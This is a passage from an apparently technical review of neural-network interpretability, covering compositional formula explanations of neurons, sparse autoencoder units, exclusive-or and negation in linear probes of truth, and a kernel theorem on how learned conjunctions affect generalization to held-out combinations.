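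The reversal comes from the difference between the two lists of concepts. Bathtubs and staircases are good evidence about what kind of room a picture shows, so a neuron that tracks them is probably useful. Single words are poor evidence about whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron fired when the hypothesis contained "nobody" and pushed the network towards "contradiction". This works surprisingly often in the training data because the people who wrote the contradictory sentences used the word a lot, but it doesn't involve reasoning about what the sentences mean. A neuron that a few words can summarize is likely to be a shortcut of this kind, while one that does something more sophisticated will fit the available formulas badly.

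A high score can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on the vocabulary the researcher supplied. Even the positive correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between neurons, and some of it may arise because certain neurons respond to scenes that are easy to recognize anyway. The correlations were also measured on ordinary images and sentences, not on held-out combinations.

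### Copy-paste images

Mu and Andreas came closer to a test of generalization when they used the formulas to make the network misclassify pictures. The neurons they studied feed directly into the network's final decision, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how strongly the neuron supports that class. One neuron that supported "clean room" also fired for ice and igloos. Its formula suggested that adding an igloo would make the network more likely to label an unrelated picture "clean room". When Mu and Andreas pasted one into a picture of a corridor, the label changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

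They did something similar with the neuron for water that isn't blue, which supported the class "swimming hole". After they turned the water in a picture blue, the network answered "grotto". With sentences, they took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". Given the premise, the new hypothesis could be true or false, since someone else might be cooking too, but the network answered "contradiction".

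These are successful predictions about new inputs, and a corridor containing an igloo is presumably a new combination of familiar things. However, Mu and Andreas predicted an error, which they could do from one alternative in the formula ("igloo") and one connection weight, without knowing whether the network has a general way of combining objects with rooms. Predicting that it will handle new combinations correctly would take much more information, because every other neuron that affects the answer must also respond appropriately.

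The examples are also few and made by hand. The igloo example worked fairly reliably across sizes and positions, but an attempt to turn a street into a fire escape was less reliable. The blue-water image fooled several other networks, while the igloo image did not. Mu and Andreas take the blue-water result as a sign that the networks had picked up the same bias from their training data. If so, someone who had noticed that bias in the data could have made the prediction without looking at any neuron.

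### Structure in the neuron or in the description

If the search were exhaustive, raising the limit on formula length could never lower the best score, because every shorter formula would still be available. So some of the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 would have occurred whatever the neurons had learned. Mu and Andreas report that the rise is statistically significant, but we learn little from that, because some rise was almost certain. Running the search on an untrained network, or scoring the formulas on images not used in the search, would better show how much the extra concepts contribute.

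It is also fairly easy for an extra concept to earn its place. Suppose a formula shares $I$ pixels with the neuron and the union contains $U$. Adding "OR igloo" brings in $a$ further pixels where the neuron fires and $e$ where it doesn't. The score improves if

$$\frac{I + a}{U + e} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{a}{e} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

At an overlap of 0.099, adding "OR igloo" raises the score if the neuron fires on more than about 9 per cent of the newly covered igloo pixels. That is far above the 0.5 per cent of pixels on which it fires overall, so the association may well be real. But at that rate the neuron would not fire on about nine-tenths of the pixels that "OR igloo" adds to its description.

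The final scores are also low in absolute terms. If the formula's mask and the neuron's mask were the same size, an overlap of 0.099 would mean they shared about 18 per cent of their pixels. Mu and Andreas stretched the neuron's activations from a coarse grid to the size of the image, which probably makes a close match difficult even for a good formula. They suggest noise, mistakes by the neuron and missing concepts as further reasons. Most of what a typical neuron responds to most strongly lies outside its formula.

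A complicated formula may describe a simple neuron. The formula for the vertical-rails neuron has three parts because nobody had labelled vertical rails, and with that label it might have had only one. Similarly, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" may describe a network that detects water, detects blue and subtracts the second from the first, but it may equally describe a neuron that responds directly to the look of muddy water, with "water" and "blue" being only the closest available labels.

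These possibilities lead to different predictions. A neuron for vertical rails should fire on a birdcage, but a neuron for cradles, buses and fire escapes should not. For the water neuron, one would look for separate "water" and "blue" neurons in earlier layers and check how they connect to it. Mu and Andreas examined only the layer just before the output and did not establish how the network builds concepts from layer to layer. They also warned against treating the formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept, or the lack of a formula as proof that it doesn't.

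### Better searches and larger vocabularies

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduces an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length. It separates pixels that have exactly one label from those that have several. It calculates the exact effect of AND, OR or AND NOT on the first group, and upper and lower limits on the effect for the second. It can then abandon a partial formula once no extension could beat the best formula found so far. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when labels overlap, between 10 and 40 per cent of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best available.

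A beam search can miss a conjunction whose parts score poorly on their own. Suppose a neuron fires only for the red square among the sixteen coloured shapes. "Red" and "square" each score 1/4, since each covers four objects and the neuron fires for one of them. "Red AND square" scores 1. But if ten other concepts score above 1/4, the search discards both "red" and "square" at the first stage and may never try them together.

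La Rosa and Gilpin's analysis also shows a problem with formulas of the form "A AND NOT B". If A and B never overlap in the images, excluding B removes nothing, so "water AND NOT igloo" has the same mask as "water". Their algorithm discards such formulas. "AND NOT B" can be evidence that B suppresses a neuron only if the exclusion changed the score, as excluding "blue" did in the table.

An optimal formula is only the best one that can be built from the available concepts. The earlier *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced human annotators with an image model that can mark the pixels for any concept a user types in. A user who suspects that a neuron detects vertical rails can add "vertical rails" to the list and run the search again. The method also gives separate formulas for weak and strong activations. On another ResNet-18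 for scene recognition, with formulas of up to three concepts, the average score was 0.21 for the weakest range of activations and 0.08 for the strongest. Human labels gave nearly the same results (0.22 and 0.07), so the low scores don't seem to be specific to one set of annotations.

Overlap on existing images is a limited test, and generative models allow a more direct one. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generate new pictures from a neuron's description and compare the neuron's response to them with its response to a control set of ordinary photographs. They checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. For a ResNet-18, the correct label scored 0.98, meaning that the neuron almost always responded more to a generated picture than to a control picture. Random labels scored 0.47, about chance. The same technique could test formulas by generating pictures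 of a combination that seldom occurs in photographs.

### Rules for autoencoder units

Researchers have also written rules for the units of sparse autoencoders. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using isolated tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads). They asked a language model to write a rule for a unit from the tokens that activate it, rather than searching through formulas. They then tested the rule on held-out tokens. A rule passed if the share of the unit's tokens that it accepted and the share of other tokens that it rejected averaged at least 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Of 150 randomly chosen units, 79 per cent got a rule and 26 per cent got one that passed.

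A high score on held-out tokens can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues' rule for the unit closest to "starts with b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. The held-out sample contained equal numbers of tokens from each group, so a rule could accept far too many tokens without losing many points. The unit also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to a b anywhere near the start of a token.

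They then looked for conjunctions of human concepts, such as "starts with s and has a space in front". A single unit matched such a conjunction well (an F1 above 0.7) in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. Pairs of units sometimes did better. In 36 per cent of the autoencoders, the tokens that activated both the "space in front" unit and the "capital letter" unit matched that conjunction well. When these autoencoders represented a conjunction, they mostly used two units active together, much like the compositional code for coloured shapes. For most conjunctions, though, neither a single unit nor a pair matched well.

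Zhang and colleagues also started from the units, taking 120 pairs that fired together much more often than chance. For 31 per cent of the pairs, a rule gave a good description of the tokens that activated both units. One pair consisted of a unit for forms of "add" and a unit for verbs of sorting and arranging. The tokens that activated both were verbs meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete.

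Rules for "A but not B", meaning tokens that activated one unit of a pair and not the other, did no better than chance. They matched the shared tokens more often than the tokens they were supposed to describe. The shared tokens were usually the most typical examples for both units, and the tokens left after removing them had little in common. These results suggest that subtracting one unit from another is not a reliable way to find a new concept. They don't refute Mu and Andreas's ten "L1 AND NOT L2" neurons, because those formulas subtract one human concept from another to describe a single neuron.

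In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the outputs of DINOv3, an existing image model, for nine kinds of picture, excluding the tench, a freshwater fish. Combinations of the learned units still picked out pictures of tench to some extent, a result they call compositional generalization. However, the experiment tests a new category rather than a new pairing of known properties. The tench was also new only to the autoencoders, because DINOv3 was trained separately, on data that may well have included many fish.

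### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on ordinary neurons too early. The best-known evidence against their view was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A formula search would presumably have described it as "cat OR car". Cammarata, who worked on the original research, now believes that he and his colleagues misread such cases. He thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If he is right, the "OR" came from the description, as with the vertical rails, and the neuron should also fire for V shapes on other objects, which would not follow from "cat OR car".

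Cammarata thinks most of the remaining puzzling neurons developed through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new uses alongside its old ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The formula "iy OR do it yourself" would describe this neuron accurately but would look arbitrary to anyone who hadn't watched it develop. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one function.

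In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026, Anthropic) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active in a passage about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of a Gospel. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, although it seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by its inputs alone. An automatic description based on when the neuron activates didn't mention John. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

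The same news report cites two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, addresses part of this criticism by testing descriptions on text. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in a large language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write new passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

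Writing such passages is a much more demanding test than measuring overlap on a fixed set of examples. Distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text is easier, because random text contains few hard cases, such as passages about Utah for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Similarly, distinguishing a neuron for "red square" from one for "red" requires red circles, which a random sample might not include. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on detecting harmful text. The selected neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

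Even with good descriptions of individual neurons, predicting what a model does would require combining them. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, which makes the task look manageable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the forum writer inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models of different sizes needed to stay within the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 38 to 22 per cent, while the number needed grew about twentyfold.

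## Negation and exclusive-or in language model activations

The formulas that Mu and Andreas found describe single neurons. Researchers can also look for "A and B" or "not A" along a direction in the activations of many neurons, usually by training a linear probe for the formula. For some formulas, the probe will almost certainly succeed if A and B can each be read from the activations, so its success is weak evidence of a compositional feature. Simple geometry shows which formulas these are.

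### The corners of a square

Suppose linear probes can read two properties, A and B, from a network's activations, and each input either has or lacks each property. One probe gives a score $a$ that is close to 1 when A is present and close to 0 when it is absent, and the other gives a similar score $b$ for B. Plotted at $(a,b)$, every input lies near a corner of a square: $(0,0)$ if it has neither property, $(1,0)$ if it has only A, $(0,1)$ if it has only B, and $(1,1)$ if it has both.

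A further linear probe on these scores amounts to a straight line across the square, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Most formulas need nothing more:

| Formula | Rule |
|---|---|
| Not A | $a < 0.5$ |
| A and B | $a + b > 1.5$ |
| A or B | $a + b > 0.5$ |
| A but not B | $a - b > 0.5$ |
| Exactly one of A and B | No straight line works |

Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so a sum or difference of scores is one too. Anyone with probes for A and B therefore has probes for the first four formulas without more training.

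Exclusive-or, or XOR, means "exactly one of A and B". If the four combinations of A and B are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that satisfy XOR are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Of the sixteen possible yes-or-no rules for two properties, a line can implement all but XOR and its opposite, "both or neither".

So if we already know that "red" and "square" are readable, a successful probe for "red and square" adds little information. It would succeed on the compositional code for coloured shapes, where no neuron responds specifically to red squares. This argument assumes that scores cluster near the corners. If properties instead come in degrees and count as present above 0.5, inputs at $(1, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 1)$ have one property each, but the point halfway between them, $(0.7, 0.7)$, has both. No line can separate that point from the other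 two, so an accurate probe for "A and B" would add somewhat more information.

A linear probe for A XOR B is more informative because it can't succeed on an exactly additive code, for the same reason that no weights on separate colour and shape neurons could pick out black circles and white triangles. If the probe succeeds, some nonlinear step has made the network's response to A depend on B.

### Alice, Bob and "not"

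Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested, in discussing one particular experiment, that language models might encode XORs even when they have no obvious use for them. He did not expect this to hold for every pair of features, but he guessed that XORs were common in neural networks. The researcher Sam Marks found the idea absurd, and in January 2024 he set out to show that language models don't generally encode XORs.

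He used about 3,000 statements on the locations of cities, half of them negations of the other half, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". He put "Alice:" in front of half the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, and recorded the 5,120 activations in layer 14 at the final full stop. He looked for the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" because he could think of no reason for a model to compute it.

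A linear probe trained on 80 per cent of the statements predicted this XOR on the remaining 20 per cent with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. It still worked after Marks centred the negated and affirmative statements separately, which prevents a linear probe from detecting whether a statement contains "not". Other pairs of features gave similar results, including one in which random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

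The baseline for these accuracies is 75 per cent, because a probe for "A or B" gives the correct answer for XOR for three of the four combinations of A and B. To see whether training was responsible, Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but preserves many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since each word still had its own vector, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75 per cent. This makes it unlikely that probes can detect XORs simply because a model has thousands of activations.

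Readers noticed that some of Marks's other probes scored well below 50 per cent, worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. He traced the problem to the small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and eight of them, including all five true ones, end up in the training set. The two left for testing are both false, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. This can lower a probe's accuracy on something unreadable, such as truth in the shuffled model, but it can't explain near-perfect accuracy on XOR. Marks also repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs as a check.

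One reader had less success with a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes read the "Alice" label and the sentiment of the review with over 90 per cent accuracy, but they read the XOR of the two with at most 75 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. A probe that detects only "or" would also reach 75 per cent, so the model may have had no XOR direction. The reader had low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, another reader found accuracy above 75 per cent only in the last layer and at one point in training. Readable XORs therefore seem to be common in some models but not universal.

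None of these experiments held out a combination. If Marks had removed every statement with both "Alice" and "not" from the training set, XOR and "or" would have had the same values on all the remaining examples, and the probe couldn't have learned the difference. Finding an XOR direction requires examples of all four combinations, so researchers can't use it to predict what the network will do with a combination that was held out.

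### Interference or useful computation

XORs could become readable by accident. Suppose a network adds a vector $v_A$ when A is present and $v_B$ when B is present, and that a small extra vector $d$ appears when both are. The four kinds of input then have the vectors

$$0, \quad v_A, \quad v_B, \quad v_A + v_B + d.$$

A probe whose weights give 1 for $v_A$, 1 for $v_B$ and $-2$ for $d$ produces the scores 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. Such weights exist as long as $d$ is not a weighted sum of $v_A$ and $v_B$. Without noise, $d$ could be arbitrarily small.

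One reader suggested that $d$ might come from attention heads, the components that move information between words in a transformer. Each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so a head that carries both A and B will carry slightly less of each when both are present. The "A" direction would then vary a little with context, as Smolensky thought the representation of coffee did, and a probe could use that variation. Another reader passed random vectors through untrained layers and found readable XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Transformers do encode features redundantly, but perhaps not to that extent.

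Marks leaned towards a related explanation. A model may have many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with "A and B", and a probe can combine them. He admitted that this was hard to reconcile with near-perfect accuracy on features as unrelated as "true" and "banana".

Alternatively, the model may compute XORs because they are useful. Once A, B and their XOR are all readable, so is every other formula in A and B, so computing the XOR early makes all of these formulas available, whichever ones later layers use. Shah added that an XOR with "not" might be what a model needs to capture the word's effect. Marks replied that this could not explain the XOR of "true" and "banana".

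No model can encode every XOR of its features. There are roughly $2^n$ XORs of $n$ features, including those of three or more. One reader used a theorem by Forster to show that reading all of them takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ activations or more, if the features can occur in any combination. By this bound, LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 activations could encode all the XORs of at most 24 features. Shah expected XORs of two features to be much more common than XORs of many, because accidental effects should weaken as more features are involved and XORs of many features have few uses.

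### Why XORs might mislead a probe

Marks worried that XOR directions could make probes fail on new data. If a researcher trains a probe for A only on examples without B, then "A" and "exactly one of A and B" have the same answer on every training example, and the probe will use both directions. When B is present, the two answers are opposite, so the XOR direction can lead the probe to the wrong one.

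We can work out what happens for a simple probe that points from the average activation without A to the average with A. Assume that the two directions are at right angles, and that A moves the activations $k$ times as far along its own direction as along the XOR direction. The strength of the probe's signal for A, with the correct sign counted as positive, is proportional to

$$k^2 + 1 \ \text{ when B is absent}, \qquad k^2 - 1 \ \text{ when B is present}.$$

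Marks argued that if the directions are equally prominent, $k$ is 1 and the signal vanishes when B is present, so the probe does no better than chance. He recognized that this argument implies more failures than actually occur, because probes often work on data that differ from their training set in some respect.

Shah replied that basic features are more prominent, or "salient", than their XORs. If $k$ is 2, the signal falls from 5 to 3, and the probe still classifies everything correctly, though with less confidence. Marks's data partly support this. "Alice" and "not" were among the three directions along which activations varied most, while their XOR began to appear only from about the sixth. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

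They still disagreed about how new the problem was. Shah saw it as an ordinary case of a misleading correlation in training data, like his example of Monster Gridworld, where agents train with monsters almost always present. Marks thought researchers could vary their data enough to break correlations with simple features, but not with every logical combination of features. The problem did occur in one case in his data, where a probe for truth trained on affirmative statements transferred poorly to negated ones.

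### Truth and the word "not"

Negating A in the square only swaps the labels on the two sides of a line. Handling the word "not" in a sentence is harder. "The city of Paris is not in Peru" is true because Paris and Peru don't match, whereas "The city of Paris is in France" is true because Paris and France do. A statement of this form is true if either the city is in the named country or the sentence contains "not", but not both. Truth across both kinds of sentence is therefore the XOR of "match" and "not", and a linear probe can't read it from a representation that only adds the two features.

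Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that truth probes can do worse than guessing on negated statements. Following Azaria and Mitchell's method, they trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from the activations of LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on six topics, such as animals and inventions, classified statements from a seventh, scientific facts, with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy on negations of those statements was only 37 to 41 per cent.

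Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on affirmative statements about all seven topics, plus 550 negated statements about companies. These probes had seen scientific facts and negated sentences in training, but not negated scientific facts. Accuracy on this held-out combination rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something correlated with truth in the training data rather than truth itself.

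A year later, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation based on two directions. They approximated the activation vector of a statement as

$$x = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic and sentence type, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

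In the city statements, the product $\tau p$ is $+1$ for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and $-1$ for both sentences if the country is Peru instead. So $t_P$ tracks whether the city is in the named country, and $t_G$ tracks whether the whole sentence is true.

If the training set contains only affirmative statements, $p$ is always 1 and a probe can't distinguish the two directions. A simple probe will point along their sum, $t_G + t_P$. Negated statements vary along $t_G - t_P$, and the strength of the probe's signal on them is

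$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

This is the same problem as Marks's, with truth as A, "not" as B and "match" as their XOR. The probe succeeds on negated statements if the general direction is longer than the polarity-sensitive direction, performs at chance if they are equally long, and gives reversed answers if the general direction is shorter.

Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions in LLaMA3-8B from several topics and tested them on another. The general direction classified affirmative and negated statements well, while the polarity-sensitive direction misclassified almost every negated statement. A classifier built on the general direction was 94 per cent accurate on unseen topics.

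Its average accuracy on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from its training data, was 75 per cent. To make half of the "and" statements true, Bürger and colleagues made each component true with a probability of about 0.71. A classifier that judged only the first component would be right about 79 per cent of the time on those statements, so the result doesn't show that the direction reflects the truth of the whole statement.

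The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated ones. The probes ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10, but ranked them well in the middle layers.

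| Layer | Truth-related variation along $t_P$ | Along $t_G$ | Affirmative-trained probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% | Backwards |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% | In transition |
| Middle layers | Declining | Dominant | Mostly correct |

The pattern fits the formula and suggests that the model first registers whether Paris goes with France, then applies "not". Bürger and colleagues examined layer 12, so the two equally prominent directions they found seem to be a stage in the computation. Poulis and colleagues dispute that these directions are universal. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failures, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of their model.

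Whether probes generalize to negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for four topics in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted anything better than chance as success, and they examined one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the directions are about equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result.

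These experiments test whether a probe generalizes, not whether the model does. A probe can fail on negated statements that the model handles correctly. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction, although there is some evidence that it does. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), moving a premise's representation along such directions influenced where a related hypothesis fell on the same direction. The probes' outputs also often changed with context that was irrelevant to the truth.

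### From representing "not" to answering correctly

Models may represent a negated phrase and still answer as if the negation were absent. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". They checked which of two candidate answers each model gave a higher probability. Accuracy was 92 to 97 per cent on the positive prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent on the negated ones, where guessing would give 50. But adding the negation shifted the odds in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of pairs.

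In two of the models, Zhou and colleagues found that attention first carries "not" to the position of the word it negates. Middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes words related to solids and liquids. To a lesser extent, these layers also suppress "gas". Attention in later layers works against this by promoting words that commonly go with the negated one, such as "bird" after "cannot fly". Disabling that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69 per cent, still far below accuracy on positive prompts. The improvement supports the explanation, but the figures probably overstate it a little, because Zhou and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each model.

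Larger commercial models also have trouble with "not", at least in unusual questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 per cent. The models may have repeated some answers because they treated the odd question as a typing error.

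Adding "not" to a question shifted Gemma 3-12B's activations in much the same direction whatever the question was about. The average cosine similarity between individual shifts and the mean shift was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical directions. Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases, so the model uses this direction. This is close to the kind of general operation Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, one that applies in the same way to any subject.

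But a constant shift carries no information about which answer to avoid. Yoon and colleagues found that later layers respond to it by weakening retrieval of the original answer and promoting a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capitals. This fails when the original answer has too much support or is itself the default, and models did repeat the original answer more often in both cases. Yoon and colleagues had already seen that pattern before they examined the mechanism, so the mechanism explains the failures but did not predict them.

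*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports the sharpest separation between what models represent and how they behave. It compared six open base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. Linear probes read the truth of negated statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. But several base models failed to use this information when asked whether a statement was true, and the further training largely corrected their answers.

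Base models' mistakes may mostly reflect that they have not learned to answer questions, which would make the mistakes weak evidence about how the models handle negation. Laubrock located the repair by swapping activations between the two versions of a model. From the middle layers onwards, it was in the activations for the text after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced. Even if the mistakes have this cause, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour, because it was almost the same for models that answered correctly and models that did not.

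## A theorem on what learned conjunctions contribute to new inputs

Finding an exclusive-or direction takes examples of all four combinations. A network trained without one of them may still have many features for conjunctions, but it isn't obvious how those features will affect its answer for the missing combination. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) worked this out exactly for a simplified kind of network. In their model, only conjunctions that occurred in training can affect the answer to a new input.

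### Similarity and the readout

The theorem covers a simplified case in which the network's features are fixed and training changes only the weights $w$ of the final readout. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations for an input $x$, the output is $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A linear probe is a readout of this kind.

The weights start at zero and change by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce the error. Each adjustment adds some multiple of the training examples' activation vectors to $w$. After training, $w$ is therefore a weighted sum of those vectors, and the output is

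$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ are the training examples and $a_i$ are numbers that training determines. The function $K$ is called a kernel, and it measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel model's answer to a new input depends only on how similar that input is to each training example.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that this similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. In the compositional code for coloured shapes, a red triangle has a similarity of 1 to a red square, 1 to a green triangle and 0 to a green square. Any two different colours are equally similar, so a model can't succeed on orange triangles just because orange looks like red. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that if the similarity between inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so does the similarity between their activations in an extremely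 wide network with random weights. Such a network also responds to conjunctions, which lets the readout fit any training set.

### The theorem

Suppose red triangles are held out. Every training example then shares its colour with a red triangle, or its shape, or neither, but never both. So the sum over training examples splits into a part that depends only on the input being red, a part that depends only on its being a triangle, and a constant, which we can absorb into either. For two parts $z_1$ and $z_2$, the theorem gives

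$$f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

for combinations in the training set, and

$$f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$$

for held-out ones. The term $f_{12}$ is what lets the model fit any labels, however irregular, and it is absent exactly where generalization begins.

A follow-up paper, *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026), shows that any such representation of two parts is equivalent, after a rotation, to one with separate units for the first part, the second part and each conjunction, plus a unit that is always on. In this rotated form, the red-triangle unit's weight starts at zero and stays there because no training example activates the unit, whereas in the local code its weight was arbitrary.

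When an input has three or more parts, learned conjunctions can contribute to the answer even if the input is new. If "large and red" and "red and square" both occurred in training, each adds a term to the answer for a large red square, even if the whole combination is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this kind of computation conjunction-wise additive.

### A worked example

Let each input have two parts, each of which is 0 or 1. Train the model on

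$$(0,0) \to 0, \quad (1,0) \to 1, \quad (0,1) \to 1$$

and hold out $(1,1)$. Each shared part adds 1 to the similarity of two inputs, and a shared conjunction adds $s$. An input's similarity to itself is therefore $k = 2 + s$. Two inputs with one part in common have a similarity of 1, and two with nothing in common have 0. To fit the training set, the numbers $a$ must satisfy

$$k\,a_{00} + a_{10} + a_{01} = 0, \quad a_{00} + k\,a_{10} = 1, \quad a_{00} + k\,a_{01} = 1,$$

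which gives $a_{10} = a_{01} = k/(k^2 - 2)$. The held-out input shares one part with $(1,0)$, one with $(0,1)$ and none with $(0,0)$, so the prediction is

$$f(1,1) = a_{10} + a_{01} = \frac{2(2+s)}{(2+s)^2 - 2}.$$

The table splits the model's answers into the terms of the theorem.

| $s$ | Value of a 0 | Value of a 1 | Extra term for the pair (1,0) | Prediction for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
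| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 6/7 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |

In each row, the value for a 1, the value for a 0 and the extra term add up to 1, the correct answer for $(1,0)$. The prediction for $(1,1)$ is twice the value for a 1.

The right answer for $(1,1)$ is 2 if the rule is a sum, 1 if it is OR and 0 if it is exclusive-or. All three rules agree on the training set, so the model gives the same prediction whichever is true. Without conjunction features it predicts the sum, and its prediction falls further below the sum as those features get stronger. A researcher who counted any output above 0.5 as "yes" would conclude that the model had learned OR if $s$ were below about 2.45, and exclusive-or if $s$ were above it. The second conclusion would be especially misleading, because the output approaches 0 only when the model has stored its training examples as separate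 items and little of what it stored applies to a new one.

### Memorization leak

At $s = 1$, three-sevenths of the model's answer for $(1,0)$ comes from the conjunction specific to that pair, and this share doesn't carry over to $(1,1)$. This happens even though the additive solution was available, because gradient descent from zero finds the weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. Two equally active features with weights of ½ produce the same output as one with a weight of 1, but the sum of their squares is ½ instead of 1. Training therefore spreads weight over every feature that can help fit the data, including the conjunctions. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the resulting damage to generalization a memorization leak.

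They derived its size for a family of addition tasks. In one example, each part stands for a whole number from −4 to 4 and the target is the sum of the two. The training set contains every pair in which at least one member comes from a chosen set of $p$ numbers. If both the chosen set and the full set average zero, the model's answer for a held-out pair is the true sum multiplied by a constant. In the weights of the worked example, their formula for the constant simplifies to

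$$m = \frac{p}{p + s}.$$

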